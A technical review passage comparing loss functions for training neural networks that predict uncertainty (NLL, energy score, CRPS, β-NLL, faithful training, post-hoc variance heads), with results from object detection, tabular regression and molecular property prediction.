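Harakeh and Waslander's main experiment combined three detectors, DETR, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, with three losses. The third loss was direct moment matching (DMM), which Feng and colleagues proposed in 2020 as an auxiliary loss. For a scalar target, DMM is |y − μ| + |σ² − (y − μ)²|, whose second term compares the predicted variance with the squared residual. DMM is not a proper scoring rule. The DETR version uses absolute values, so its expected loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the median squared residual. For Gaussian noise, that median is 45% of the true variance, which makes the predicted standard deviation a third too small.

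They added a second branch to each detector to output a covariance matrix. This branch was a copy of the one that predicts the box. They trained one version with correlated coordinates and one without, and reported the better one. The energy score has no simple closed form in four dimensions, so they estimated it from 1,000 random draws per box, which added very little computation.

Detectors were hard to train with the NLL. RetinaNet did not converge with it when the box coordinates were modeled as correlated. For RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, Harakeh and Waslander started with the ordinary box loss and phased in the probabilistic one over 250,000 steps, giving it a weight of only 9% at the halfway point. They found this essential for convergence with the NLL. They started DETR from weights already trained for 500 passes through the data, then trained it for 50 more with the new loss.

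All training used COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects in 80 categories. The test data were the COCO validation images, copies of them with 18 kinds of corruption at three strengths, and two sets of images from another collection, OpenImages. One set, which Harakeh and Waslander call shifted data, had 9,351 images with the same 80 categories. The other, used as out-of-distribution data, had 1,852 images with no objects from those categories.

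In the table below, mean average precision (mAP) measures detection accuracy, and higher is better. The calibration error is for the box coordinates, and lower is better.

| Detector | Loss | mAP, COCO (%) | mAP, OpenImages (%) | Calibration error, COCO | Calibration error, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | NLL | 37.10 | 35.16 | 0.0512 | 0.0331 |
| DETR | DMM | 39.82 | 38.88 | 0.0091 | 0.0171 |
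| DETR | Energy score | 39.96 | 39.31 | 0.0068 | 0.0167 |
| RetinaNet | NLL | 35.11 | 34.60 | 0.0242 | 0.0176 |
| RetinaNet | DMM | 36.28 | 34.84 | 0.0102 | 0.0189 |
| RetinaNet | Energy score | 36.02 | 34.97 | 0.0059 | 0.0138 |
| Faster R-CNN | NLL | 37.14 | 34.30 | 0.0049 | 0.0133 |
| Faster R-CNN | DMM | 37.24 | 34.42 | 0.0112 | 0.0229 |
| Faster R-CNN | Energy score | 37.32 | 34.75 | 0.0051 | 0.0121 |

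On COCO, the energy score reduced the calibration error by a factor of 7.5 for DETR and 4 for RetinaNet, while for Faster R-CNN the NLL did as well as the energy score. DETR and RetinaNet also had higher entropy with the NLL than with the energy score at every level of IOU, including for boxes that closely matched the truth. Faster R-CNN had similar entropy with both losses.

Harakeh and Waslander trace the difference to the boxes on which each detector computes its loss during training. DETR's training included the most boxes with a low IOU and Faster R-CNN's the fewest. Under the NLL, detectors trained with more of these boxes had higher entropy, while under the energy score all three had about the same entropy. We would expect this from the example with 10% large residuals. But the evidence is only a correlation across three detectors, which also differ in architecture and in how training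 began. Changing the share of low-IOU boxes in a single detector's training would be a stronger test.

The high entropy could also have come from worse means, since poorly fitted means leave large residuals and so a large variance. Harakeh and Waslander rule this out because the squared errors were very similar for all three losses. But they computed those errors within groups defined by IOU, which makes similar errors likely whichever loss is used. DETR also produced more false positives (boxes that barely overlap any true object) with the NLL than with the energy score, 12,604 compared with 9,761. So the NLL probably harmed both DETR's boxes and their variances.

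### Which boxes gain from the wider variance

For boxes that matched an object well, DETR and RetinaNet scored better after training with the energy score, even when Harakeh and Waslander measured them by NLL. For badly placed boxes, with an IOU between 0.1 and 0.5, the NLL-trained versions scored better because their wide variance was closer to the truth. Harakeh and Waslander recommend the energy score because good boxes outnumber badly placed ones by at least two to one. That is reasonable if every box counts equally, but the choice is less clear if a badly placed box with a narrow error bar does much more damage than a good box with a wide one.

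Their results also show that the energy score barely penalizes a variance that is too small, as the row for 0.1 in the earlier table also shows. Networks trained with DMM had the lowest entropy and a much higher NLL than networks trained with the energy score, yet their energy scores were similar. The NLL has the opposite weakness, since DETR could keep it almost constant on good boxes by predicting high entropy regardless of the error. Harakeh and Waslander therefore advise reporting both.

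### Too few bad boxes to learn from

A useful variance should fall as the predicted box becomes more accurate. DETR's entropy fell steadily as IOU rose, with all three losses. With RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, entropy rose with IOU up to about 0.5, fell between 0.5 and 0.9, then rose again, so some of the best boxes had wider error bars than mediocre ones.

The likely cause is the rule for choosing regression targets, the pairs of predicted and true boxes used to compute the loss. RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN use fixed IOU thresholds, and their pairs had IOUs mostly between 0.5 and 0.9 throughout training. DETR matches boxes to objects by an optimal assignment, and its pairs covered the whole IOU range. Harakeh and Waslander conclude that the threshold rules work well for learning the mean but provide too narrow a range of data for learning the variance.

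A variance network thus learns what a bad box looks like from the same bad boxes that raised DETR's entropy under the NLL. Removing them from training would lower the entropy on good boxes but leave the variance unreliable on bad ones. In these experiments, training DETR with the energy score kept the full range of examples and avoided the inflated entropy.

### Entropy on unfamiliar images

For the out-of-distribution test, Harakeh and Waslander compared the entropy of false positives, which have no true box to measure error against. With every loss they used, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN had the lowest entropy on COCO, higher entropy on the shifted images and the highest on the out-of-distribution images. DETR showed the same order with the NLL and the energy score, but with DMM its entropy did not separate familiar from unfamiliar images. They conclude that variance networks can reliably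 capture a shift in the data.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. They compared histograms and did not report how often a threshold on entropy would classify a single detection correctly. Box size may also have contributed. They computed entropy in pixel coordinates, where doubling the size of a box and its error bars adds 4 log 2, about 2.8 nats, without changing relative accuracy. Comparing boxes of equal size would settle this. Still, the result is a counterexample to the idea that the predicted variance never responds to unfamiliar inputs.

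### CRPS and likelihood in later work

Training with these scores has become more common. *Variational Augmented Invertible Koopman Autoencoder for probabilistic time series forecasting* (2026) attributes the growing popularity of CRPS partly to the known pitfalls of the NLL, citing Detlefsen and colleagues, and lists several recent atmospheric models that use CRPS. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) applies the energy score to language models because it requires only samples, not a formula for the density. This adoption shows that the scores are practical, but provides little evidence about whether they give a Gaussian network better variances.

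Brunzema and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using models that predict a system's next state and then feed their predictions back in. On 18 dynamical systems, training with the CRPS over several steps gave better long-range predictions than training with the NLL on single steps. One reason is that the CRPS has bounded derivatives. Its derivative with respect to σ lies between −0.56 and 0.23, so one extreme residual can cancel the effect of only two or three perfect predictions. Under the NLL, a residual of ten standard deviations cancels the effect of 99. When the models were trained on their own rollouts, the log score could produce gradients orders of magnitude larger than those of the CRPS. But the models use a single noise variance for all inputs, so the experiment is much stronger evidence about robustness to outliers than about whether error bars are wide in the right places.

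The asymmetry also affects comparisons between finished forecasts. Buchweitz and colleagues ranked forecasters from the Covid-19 Forecast Hub and from M5, a retail forecasting competition, by log likelihood and by CRPS. Forecasters with relatively wide distributions generally ranked at least as high under log likelihood as under CRPS, and those with narrow distributions generally ranked at least as high under CRPS as under log likelihood. Choosing a model by CRPS is therefore somewhat more likely to select an overconfident one than choosing by log likelihood.

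Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, measured calibration on 57 tabular data sets with between 135 and 50,000 examples. They trained networks that output a mixture of Gaussians, once with the NLL and once with CRPS, and a third network that predicts quantiles and in effect minimises CRPS. With the NLL, the calibration error was high on many of the data sets, and on 11 of the 57 it was too large to be explained by chance. They conclude that the networks they studied, including those trained with CRPS, are miscalibrated on a significant number of data sets. Corrections made after training, using separate calibration data, improved calibration. The study does not directly test the asymmetry in networks that predict a single Gaussian. A mixture can combine a narrow Gaussian for the usual small residuals with a wide one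 for the occasional large ones, so training with the NLL need not widen every prediction to cover a few bad ones.

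## Why can likelihood training leave the mean badly fitted and call the error noise?

A network trained with the NLL can leave part of a curve unfitted even if it has the capacity to fit it and the data contain almost no noise. The loss divides the mean's gradient by the predicted variance, so points with a high predicted variance have little influence on the mean. Where the fit is poor, the predicted variance grows to match the squared error, which reduces the influence of those points further. The mean there may then stop improving, and the high predicted variance makes the error look like noise.

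### A sine wave that stays unfitted

Seitzer and colleagues demonstrated this on 1,000 evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 12. The targets were 0.4·sin(2πx) plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the data trace twelve almost noiseless waves. A network with two hidden layers of 128 units missed part of the curve even after ten million updates with the NLL. With squared error, it fitted the curve as well as the noise allows after about 100,000 updates. No optimiser setting they tried with the NLL brought the root mean squared error (RMSE) below 0.1, ten times the noise's standard deviation. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023), in *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*, reproduced the failure with random inputs between 0 and 10, and longer training did not fix it either.

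The mean is badly fitted here because training fails to reach a much lower loss that is available. A flat line through the waves leaves a mean squared residual of 0.08, and using that as the variance gives a loss of about −0.8 per point, leaving out the constant. The true curve with the true variance gives −4.1. In the object detectors of the previous section, by contrast, a wide variance gave the lowest loss available to a network that could not identify its bad boxes.

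### Equal errors with weights of 100 to 1

If two points have predicted variances of 0.01 and 1, and the mean is off by the same amount at both, the derivative of the NLL with respect to the predicted mean is 100 times larger at the first point. If each variance instead equals the squared residual, the residuals are 0.1 and 1, and the derivative is ten times larger at the point with the smaller error. Under squared error, it would be a tenth as large there as at the other point.

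The imbalance also reinforces itself. If training reduces the first residual to 0.01 and the variance falls with it, the ratio of the weights becomes 10,000 to 1. In the sine experiment, the variance of a well-fitted stretch can fall to 0.0001 while that of a flat stretch stays near 0.08, which is 800 times larger.

Seitzer and colleagues show that the NLL's gradient for the mean is proportional to the gradient of squared error on a resampled data set, where the chance of drawing each point is proportional to one over its predicted variance. With only the two points above, the first would make up 99% of the draws. In the sine experiment, the effective chance of drawing a point from the badly fitted region fell from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000.

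### Features that start too flat

Something must first make the fit uneven. Seitzer and colleagues observed that the network first learned roughly the best straight line, with a variance that matched the residuals. This state is locally stable because the waves rise above the line about as much as they fall below it, so the upward and downward updates to the mean roughly cancel. To leave this state, the network needs hidden units whose outputs bend within a single wave.

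They measured this by how much the slopes of the last hidden layer's outputs varied within a small neighbourhood of each input. The variation was low everywhere at first. It then grew, starting from the left, in the parts of the curve that the network later fitted, and stayed low in the part that remained badly fitted. This is suggestive, but fitting a wave would itself bend the features, so the measurement does not establish whether the bending or the fit came first. Squared-error training also has to form these features and still fits every wave, which suggests that flat features start the imbalance and the variance weighting preserves it.

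A second explanation, from Sluijterman and colleagues, is that the loss has many local minima. They consider 100 points scattered around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another 100 around 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model fits a separate variance to each group but only one mean to both. A mean near 2 with a large variance for the second group is a local minimum, and so is a mean near 5 with a large variance for the first. The minimum near 5 has the lower loss, by about 0.8 per point, but a model whose mean starts near 2 will stay there.

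### β-NLL

Seitzer and colleagues propose multiplying each point's loss by its predicted variance s raised to a power β between 0 and 1:

β-NLL = [s^β] · ( ½ log s + r²/(2s) )

Here r is the residual, and the square brackets mark a "stop gradient", an instruction to treat the enclosed factor as a constant when computing derivatives. The derivatives are then

∂/∂μ = (μ − y) / s^(1−β)

∂/∂s = (s − r²) / (2s^(2−β))

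Both gradients are still zero at μ = y and s = r², so only the influence of each point has changed. The stop gradient is essential because without it, the loss at β = 1 would be ½ s log s + ½ r², which is lowest at s ≈ 0.37 whatever the residual.

The table below gives the weights for the two points with variances of 0.01 and 1. The last column compares the gradient on log s that the same relative error in the variance produces at each point.

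| β | Weights on equal errors in the mean | Share of draws | Push on log s for equal relative errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (NLL) | 100 to 1 | 99% and 1% | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 to 1 | 91% and 9% | 1 to 10 |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% and 50% | 1 to 100 |

At β = 1 the mean output receives the same gradient as under squared error, but the network learns the variance more slowly at low-noise points than at high-noise ones. The correction therefore moves the imbalance from the mean to the variance, which may be why Seitzer and colleagues generally found β = 0.5 the best compromise.

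The experiments covered tabular data, two tasks of predicting how an object will move (ObjectSlide and the robot-arm task Fetch-PickAndPlace), image generation and depth estimation. The table gives test results for some of these. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the squared-error column uses a fixed variance of 1.

| Data | RMSE, NLL | RMSE, β = 0.5 | RMSE, squared error | Log-likelihood, NLL | Log-likelihood, β = 0.5 |
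|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2.25 | 1.12 | 0.92 | −3.22 | −2.41 |
| Yacht | 1.22 | 2.35 | 0.78 | −2.86 | −2.47 |
| ObjectSlide | 0.0192 | 0.0064 | 0.0068 | 7.97 | 9.28 |
| Fetch-PickAndPlace | 0.00163 | 0.00096 | 0.00103 | 18.7 | 24.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.143 | 1,940 | 1,639 |
| Depth (NYUv2) | 0.385 | 0.379 | 0.378 | −4.52 | −7.50 |

β-NLL clearly improved the mean on the motion tasks, where it also gave good results over a wide range of learning rates and network sizes while the NLL did not. On Yacht, which has only 308 examples, the RMSE got worse. The log-likelihood fell on Fashion-MNIST and depth estimation, so better means did not always bring better distributions. Squared error had the lowest RMSE or tied for it on all 12 tabular datasets, compared with seven for β = 0.5 and five for the NLL.

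### Training the mean as if the variance were absent

Even at β = 1, the variance can affect the mean through the hidden layers they share. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022) remove this influence too in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*. They call a variance network "faithful" if its mean is at least as accurate as that of the same network trained with squared error and no variance output.

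Their method multiplies the mean's gradient by the predicted variance, which cancels the division by that variance and leaves μ − y. It also stops the variance's gradient from reaching any shared layer. Every update to the shared layers and the mean output is then the same as under squared error, so the network has the same mean throughout training as one trained on squared error with the same random seed. The variance output learns by likelihood from the residuals and from whatever features the shared layers learned by fitting the mean.

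Stirn and colleagues tested this on a curve with 498 points in the middle and one isolated point on each side. The NLL-trained mean badly missed the isolated point at x = 9.5, the variance there rose, and the mean never recovered. Setting β = 0.5 only partly fixed the problem, but with β = 1 and with faithful training the mean reached both points. They also compared the methods on 11 tabular data sets, with targets scaled to a variance of 1. NLL training gave an RMSE of 0.53 on Naval and 0.66 on Yacht, while squared error and faithful training each gave about 0.02 on both.

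An accurate mean did not guarantee a good variance. On the Boston housing data, faithful training had an average log-likelihood of −17.4, compared with −2.0 for NLL training, and its calibration error was three times as large. With only about 500 examples, the mean probably overfitted and left training residuals smaller than the noise. Stirn and colleagues report that their method was best or tied for best in calibration on eight of the 11 datasets, but that count excludes any model whose mean was significantly worse than the squared-error baseline, including the NLL model on Boston.

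### Natural parameters

A Gaussian can also be described by its natural parameters, η₁ = μ/σ² and η₂ = −1/(2σ²). In *Effective Bayesian Heteroscedastic Regression with Deep Neural Networks*, Immer, Palumbo and colleagues propose that the network output these instead of the mean and variance. *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models* (2022) used the same idea. One network output is η₁, and the other, z, gives η₂ = −½ exp(z), which keeps the variance positive.

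In these terms the NLL, without its constant, is

−η₁y − η₂y² − η₁²/(4η₂) − ½ log(−2η₂)

When the Gaussian negative log-likelihood is written in natural parameters, its derivative with respect to η₁ = μ/σ² is μ − y, with no division by the variance. The loss is also jointly convex in the two natural parameters, so for a fixed input any local minimum is a global one. This convexity does not carry over to the weights of a deep network.

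A drawback of the change is that the mean is now η₁σ². The same step in η₁ moves the mean 100 times as far at a variance of 1 as at a variance of 0.01, which favours the badly fitted points. Any error in η₂ also shifts the mean. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a study of networks for particle physics, similarly objects that uncertainty about the model spreads over both parameters and complicates the optimisation. In its tests on data without noise, the natural version of the loss was the least accurate of three. The ordinary NLL was the most accurate, ahead of squared error, so likelihood training does not always harm the mean.

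### A prior on the variance

The loop occurs only if some predicted variances become much larger than others. In *Variational Variance*, Stirn and Knowles (2020) discourage both very large and very small variances with a prior, a distribution chosen in advance to describe which values are plausible. Their network outputs a mean and the two parameters of a Gamma distribution over the precision λ = 1/σ². The loss is the expected NLL under that distribution plus a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted distribution lies from the prior. In the mean's gradient, the expected precision replaces 1/σ².

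Suppose the prior is a Gamma distribution with both parameters equal to 1. At a point with residual r, the loss is lowest when the expected precision is 1.5/(1 + r²/2). Residuals of 0.1 and 1 then get weights of 1.49 and 1.00, instead of 100 and 1. But the predicted variance at the first point is about 2, far above the squared residual of 0.01, so a prior on the wrong scale would make the error bars badly wrong. More data would not correct this error, because the loss adds the divergence again for every data point.

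Stirn and Knowles therefore compared several priors, including some that the network learns. The most successful, VBEM*, is a mixture of Gamma distributions with learned parameters and input-dependent proportions. It had the highest log-likelihood on five of ten tabular data sets. In the comparison by Seitzer and colleagues, VBEM* tied for the best log-likelihood on eight of 12 tabular data sets, while β-NLL with β = 0.5 did so on five. On ObjectSlide, however, VBEM* had an RMSE of 0.028, which was more than four times that of β-NLL and worse than that of plain NLL. VBEM* also requires random sampling at every training step, which β-NLL does not.

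### Warm-up and separate penalties

The oldest remedy, recommended by Nix and Weigend, is to hold the variance constant at first and train only the mean. During this warm-up all errors have equal weight. Sluijterman and colleagues point out that later users mostly dropped the step, and show that it repairs the sine fit, though the variance then seemed to overfit slightly. In their example with two groups, squared error would place the mean near 3.5. This is just past the ridge between the two minima, at about 3.4, so the loss falls from there toward the better minimum at 5.

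Sluijterman and colleagues also give the mean and the variance separate weight penalties, because one function may be much smoother than the other. A strong penalty on the variance keeps it from rising sharply around a badly fitted stretch, so the points there keep their influence on the fit. With separate penalties, the network fitted the sine wave without a warm-up, which it had not done with equal penalties. If the variance penalty is too strong, however, the network can't follow noise that varies. Wong-Toi and colleagues later used separate penalties to counter collapse.

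They tested both changes on seven tabular data sets and chose the penalties by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model on part of the training data and scores it on the rest. On Yacht, the RMSE was 8.87 with neither change, 3.31 with separate penalties, 1.00 with a warm-up and 0.92 with both. On Energy, it was 2.20 with neither, 0.47 with separate penalties, 0.85 with a warm-up and 0.51 with both. Neither change improved the RMSE on Boston housing. The best penalty on the variance was usually equal to the one on the mean or ten times larger, and never smaller.

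The baseline of 8.87 on Yacht is far higher than the 1.22 that Seitzer and colleagues obtained there with the same loss. The data splits and networks differ, but Seitzer's group also tuned the learning rate and ended training when validation results stopped improving. The damage the NLL does to the mean therefore depends heavily on how the network is trained, and a fix can look much better against a poorly trained baseline than against a carefully trained one. A warm-up with separate penalties is a sensible first choice because it leaves the loss unchanged and needs only a second penalty strength. Faithful training is safer when an accurate mean matters most and the user has enough data to keep the residuals realistic.

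### When the weighting is right

Kendall and Gal regard the weighting as an advantage because it lets the network discount outliers and noisy targets. Statistical theory supports this when the variance really is noise. Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity with noise variances of 0.01 and 1. The plain average has a standard deviation of 0.50, but an average weighted 100 to 1 toward the more precise instrument has a standard deviation of 0.10. Sluijterman and colleagues extend the argument to regression. In a linear model with known noise variances, inverse-variance weighting gives the most precise unbiased linear estimate, and full maximum likelihood has a similar advantage in large samples.

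The argument assumes that high variance indicates noise. Early in training, it may only indicate that the mean has not yet fitted the data, in which case the weighting gives more weight to regions that were easy to fit. On ObjectSlide, Seitzer and colleagues found that the points NLL training had given a high variance and effectively dropped were the most important ones, where non-trivial physical interactions took place.

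There is only modest evidence that the weighting helps in practice. When Sluijterman and colleagues used a warm-up and separate penalties, continuing to train the mean together with the variance was not consistently better than freezing the mean. However, Stirn and colleagues acknowledge that faithful training can never beat squared error, while β-NLL sometimes does. In their data on how well guide molecules direct a gene-silencing protein, β = 0.5 reduced the RMSE from 0.279 to 0.272 on one set and from 0.294 to 0.286 on another.

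If a squared-error network with the same architecture makes much smaller errors on new data in a region where the variance network predicts a high variance, at least part of that variance is misfit. Stirn and colleagues separated misfit from noise in images of handwritten digits, using a network that compresses and reconstructs each image. They trained one model on clean images and another on copies with noise added in a rectangular patch. The model trained on clean images still predicted some variance, mainly at the edges of the strokes, where its reconstructions were poor. Subtracting this from the other model's variance recovered the added noise. The method requires clean copies of the data, which biologists can approximate by averaging repeated measurements.

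### No guarantee outside the data

None of these repairs guarantees a reliable variance outside the training data. β-NLL, faithful training and the natural parameters change how the network learns from the training points, and a warm-up changes the order in which it learns. Penalties on the weights do affect the variance everywhere, but making it smooth doesn't necessarily make it large where there is no data. *Cooperative Bayesian and variance networks disentangle aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties* (2025) therefore trains a variance network together with a Bayesian network that supplies the epistemic uncertainty.

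The prior of Stirn and Knowles favours some variances before any data arrive, but its divergence term enters the loss only at training inputs. They trained on inputs between 0 and 10 and tested between −4 and 14. Of the eight priors in that test, only two, the standard Gamma and a mixture with fixed parameters, consistently gave a variance above the true one outside the training interval. Both also overestimated the variance on parts of the training interval, and the standard Gamma had parameters fitted to the true precisions, which a user would not know.

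## Does it help to fit the variance afterwards, on held-out data?

Fitting the variance on held-out data corrects its overall size, because the mean was not fitted to the noise in those targets. Multiplying every predicted variance by one number is often enough. Another method trains the mean alone and then learns the whole variance function, and it worked well on two large chemistry models. Neither method provides evidence about the variance at inputs unlike the held-out ones.

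### Nix and Weigend's three phases

Nix and Weigend already used held-out data in 1994. They split the data at random into halves A and B and trained in three phases:

1. They fitted the mean to A with squared error, stopping when the error on B was lowest.
2. They froze the mean and trained the variance output to predict the squared errors on B. They avoided A here because an overfitted mean would make the variance much too small.
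3. They split the data afresh and trained all the weights together with the NLL on one half, stopping when the NLL on the other half was lowest.

The first phase is the warm-up from the previous section, which protects the mean. Exchanging the halves protects the variance.

They tested the procedure on 1,000 simulated points with known noise, then evaluated it on 100,000 new ones. The NLL was 0.88 after the first phase, with a constant variance, 0.57 after the second and 0.46 after the third. The true mean and variance would have given 0.44, so the second phase closed 72% of the gap between the first phase and the true values. The third phase also improved the mean, mainly where the noise was low.

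But the third phase removes the separation by again training the mean and the variance on the same residuals, leaving only early stopping to protect against collapse. This was enough for a network with ten hidden units per output, but a network that can fit every target exactly needs more protection.

The held-out half must also be independent of the training half. For the laser record, Nix and Weigend interpolated 1,000 readings into 31,200 training patterns and apparently split these at random. Most held-out patterns would then have fallen between close neighbours in the training half. The squared error on a later stretch of the record was about ten times that on the training data, which may be why the error bars there were too narrow.

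### Why held-out residuals are larger

Suppose that y = f(x) + ε, where f is the true curve and the noise ε has variance σ². Let μ̂ be the fitted mean. The expected squared residual at a training point is

E[(y − μ̂)²] = σ² + E[(f − μ̂)²] − 2 Cov(ε, μ̂)

The covariance is positive if the fitted mean follows the noise in its own target. At a held-out point it is zero, because the noise there did not affect the fit. In the earlier linear example, the error of the mean adds 0.4σ² to the mean squared residual on both training and new targets, while the covariance term removes 0.8σ² on training targets only. The mean squared residual was therefore 60% of the noise variance on training targets and 140% on new ones.

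A variance fitted to held-out residuals includes both the aleatoric (noise) variance and the squared error of the predicted mean. It is therefore larger than the aleatoric variance, but it is the right quantity for a prediction interval.

### One factor for every error bar

*Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) proposes multiplying every predicted standard deviation by a constant s, chosen on a separate validation set. The predicted means don't change. The s² that minimizes the NLL on the validation set is the average of r²/σ² over its points, where r is the residual and σ is the predicted standard deviation.

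Fitting s takes little held-out data because it is a single number. With Gaussian residuals, the standard error of s is about 5% with 200 held-out points and 0.7% with 10,000. *Single-Transit Parameter Estimation with Calibrated Uncertainties* (2026), an astronomy paper, still uses this method, fitting one factor for each quantity that its network predicts.

Multiplying every predicted variance by the same factor does not change the ratio between any two of them. If the network predicts the same variance for a noisy input and a low-noise one, the two variances will still be equal after rescaling.

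### Variance heads on a frozen network

Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2026), who objected to penalising the mean for the sake of the variance, use held-out data to learn the ratios as well. They train a network with squared error and freeze it. Each layer l turns the input into a list of features, z_l. On the held-out data they fit a "variance head" to each layer by minimising the NLL:

σ_l²(x) = softplus(w_l · z_l(x))

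The only new parameters are the weights w_l. For molecules, the method applies the head to each atom and sums the results. The Gaussians from all the layers share the same mean, and the final prediction is an equal mixture of them. Once the features are stored, fitting the heads takes about one hour on an ordinary processor, compared with about 16 GPU hours to train one of the networks in the paper's main experiment.

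Mixing limits the effect of a single bad head on the prediction. If four of five heads assign the target the same density and the fifth assigns it almost none, the mixture's NLL is only log(5/4), or about 0.22, higher than theirs. On one target, the last-layer head alone had a test NLL of 38.2, while the mixture had −1.48.

The main experiment used QM9, a collection of small molecules with computed chemical properties. Jordahn and colleagues trained PaiNN, a graph network, on 110,000 molecules, held out 10,000 and tested on 10,381. They compared the mixture with a constant variance and with four networks that learned the mean and variance together: plain NLL, β-NLL, faithful training and natural parameters. Each of these received one scaling factor fitted on the held-out molecules. The table gives the test NLL (lower is better) for six of the ten properties.

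| Property | Plain NLL, before rescaling | Plain NLL, rescaled | β-NLL, rescaled | Faithful, rescaled | Constant variance | Mixture of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarisability | 127 | −1.36 | −1.40 | −0.67 | −0.41 | −1.04 |
| HOMO energy | 281 | −1.94 | −1.92 | −1.72 | −1.69 | −1.96 |
| Zero-point energy | −4.49 | −4.81 | −4.95 | −4.12 | −4.15 | −4.97 |
| Internal energy at 0 K (U₀) | 28.5 | −2.93 | −2.86 | −2.32 | −2.85 | −3.46 |
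| Free energy | 31.1 | −2.84 | −2.90 | −1.48 | −2.74 | −3.16 |
| Heat capacity | 31.5 | −2.02 | −2.03 | −1.91 | −1.91 | −2.04 |

The mixture had the best NLL on nine of the ten properties, but the margin was large only on four closely related energies, two of which are in the table. It probably did poorly on polarisability because the squared-error network's mean was inaccurate.

Jordahn and colleagues also varied the amount of held-out data for one of these energies, the internal energy U. With only 200 held-out molecules, the mixture still beat the end-to-end networks. But the mean networks apparently came from the main experiment, which used all 10,000 held-out molecules in deciding when to stop training. The experiment shows that 200 molecules can be enough to fit the variance heads, but not that they are enough for the whole procedure.

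The second experiment used two models that would be too expensive to retrain, UMA and AllScAIP. Both predict the energy of molecules and were trained on about 100 million examples from the OMol25 data set. Jordahn and colleagues fitted the heads on 10,000 further molecules, tested on another 10,000, and repeated this three times. They also tried a single head that takes all the layers as input.

| Model | NLL, constant variance | NLL, single head | NLL, mixture | Calibration error, constant variance | Calibration error, single head | Calibration error, mixture |
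|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMA | 0.290 | 2.07 | −1.36 | 0.209 | 0.105 | 0.133 |
| AllScAIP | −0.354 | −1.59 | −1.94 | 0.186 | 0.025 | 0.053 |

The mixture clearly beat a constant variance on both models, but part of its advantage in NLL may come from its heavier tails. A mixture of narrow and wide Gaussians has heavier tails than a single Gaussian, so a few large errors raise its NLL less. On UMA, the single head was better calibrated than the constant variance but had a much worse NLL, which suggests that a few targets lay far outside its error bars. Comparing the mixture with a heavy-tailed distribution of constant width would have shown how much of its gain came from predicting which molecules have large errors. The single head's improved calibration on both models suggests that at least some of the gain did.

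The advantage was smaller outside chemistry. On the California Housing data, the mixture had an NLL of 0.519 and the single head 0.490. β-NLL reached 0.449 even without rescaling. On Year, a larger tabular data set, the methods were almost equal.

In their revised appendix, Jordahn and colleagues measured how often the intervals contained the target, averaged over 13 prediction tasks. The mixture's nominal 80% intervals contained 89% of targets, and its 99% intervals contained 98.8%. The single head's intervals were closer at the 80% level, containing 82% of targets, but at the 99% level they contained only 96.9%. By the interval score, which rewards narrow intervals and penalises missed targets, the single head ranked first on average, β-NLL second and the mixture third. In the revised abstract, Jordahn and colleagues accordingly call the method competitive with end-to-end training, whereas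 in the March version they claimed that it outperformed every other method they compared.

### Do features learned for the mean keep the noise?

A frozen network can supply only the information its features still contain. Jordahn and colleagues illustrate this with y = a·x₁ + b·x₂²·ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. Because the mean depends only on x₁ and the noise level only on x₂, a network trained with squared error can discard x₂ without losing accuracy.

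Suppose b = 1 and x₂ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, independently of x₁. The true standard deviation then ranges from 0 to 1. A variance head that receives only x₁ does best by predicting a standard deviation of about 0.45 everywhere. Fitting it on held-out data will make that prediction right on average, but no amount of held-out data can make up for not having x₂ as an input.

Research on "neural collapse" gives some reason to expect such losses. *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (2024) reports that the last layer's features shrink towards a space with as many dimensions as there are targets. With a single target, that space has one dimension, so if the collapse were complete, a variance head on the last layer could depend only on the predicted mean. The collapse disappears without regularisation. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression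 Collapse*, find the same structure below the last layer, so moving the variance head to an earlier layer may not always be enough.

On QM9, heads on the last two layers were usually the worst, and those on the middle layers were better. Faithful training also did badly on several energies, which fits the argument because its variance output takes only the last layer as input and cannot influence what that layer learns.

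A later test weakens this explanation. In the revised appendix, Jordahn and colleagues replaced the linear head on the last layer with a small neural network. This closed the gap to the best earlier layer on ten of 13 tasks and narrowed it on one more. In most cases, then, the last layer still contained the information about the variance, but a linear head could not extract it. The results were consistent with a real loss of information on only two tasks, predicting one of the energies and predicting age from photographs of faces. Linear heads on earlier layers are still more practical, because the small networks could fail badly when the weight penalty was wrong.

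Learned features may also matter less than they seem to. For U₀, Jordahn and colleagues fitted variance heads to random transformations of features from an untrained network. The best test result from many settings was an NLL of −3.12, compared with −2.85 for a constant variance and −2.93 for rescaled plain NLL training. Picking the best test result makes the −3.12 somewhat optimistic, but it still suggests that a good part of the benefit on this target came from fitting the variance to held-out residuals.

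### Does end-to-end training fail at all?

Likelihood training hardly damaged the mean on QM9, which disagrees with much of the earlier literature. Stirn and colleagues and Immer and colleagues both warn that such damage can occur. Compared with squared error, plain NLL training made the mean absolute error about 4% higher on U₀ and 5% lower on the HOMO energy. In the March version of their paper, Jordahn and colleagues report much larger errors with natural parameters on four energies, which they attribute to the scale of the data. In their revised appendix, that method's likelihoods are close to those of the other methods, so the problem was probably fixable.

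The NLLs before rescaling show that the variances had collapsed. For the HOMO energy, the NLL fell from 281 to −1.94 after rescaling, which implies that the root mean square error was roughly 24 times what the network had predicted. The factor was about 8 for U₀ and only about 1.6 for the zero-point energy. This matches the collapsed regime that Wong-Toi and colleagues found.

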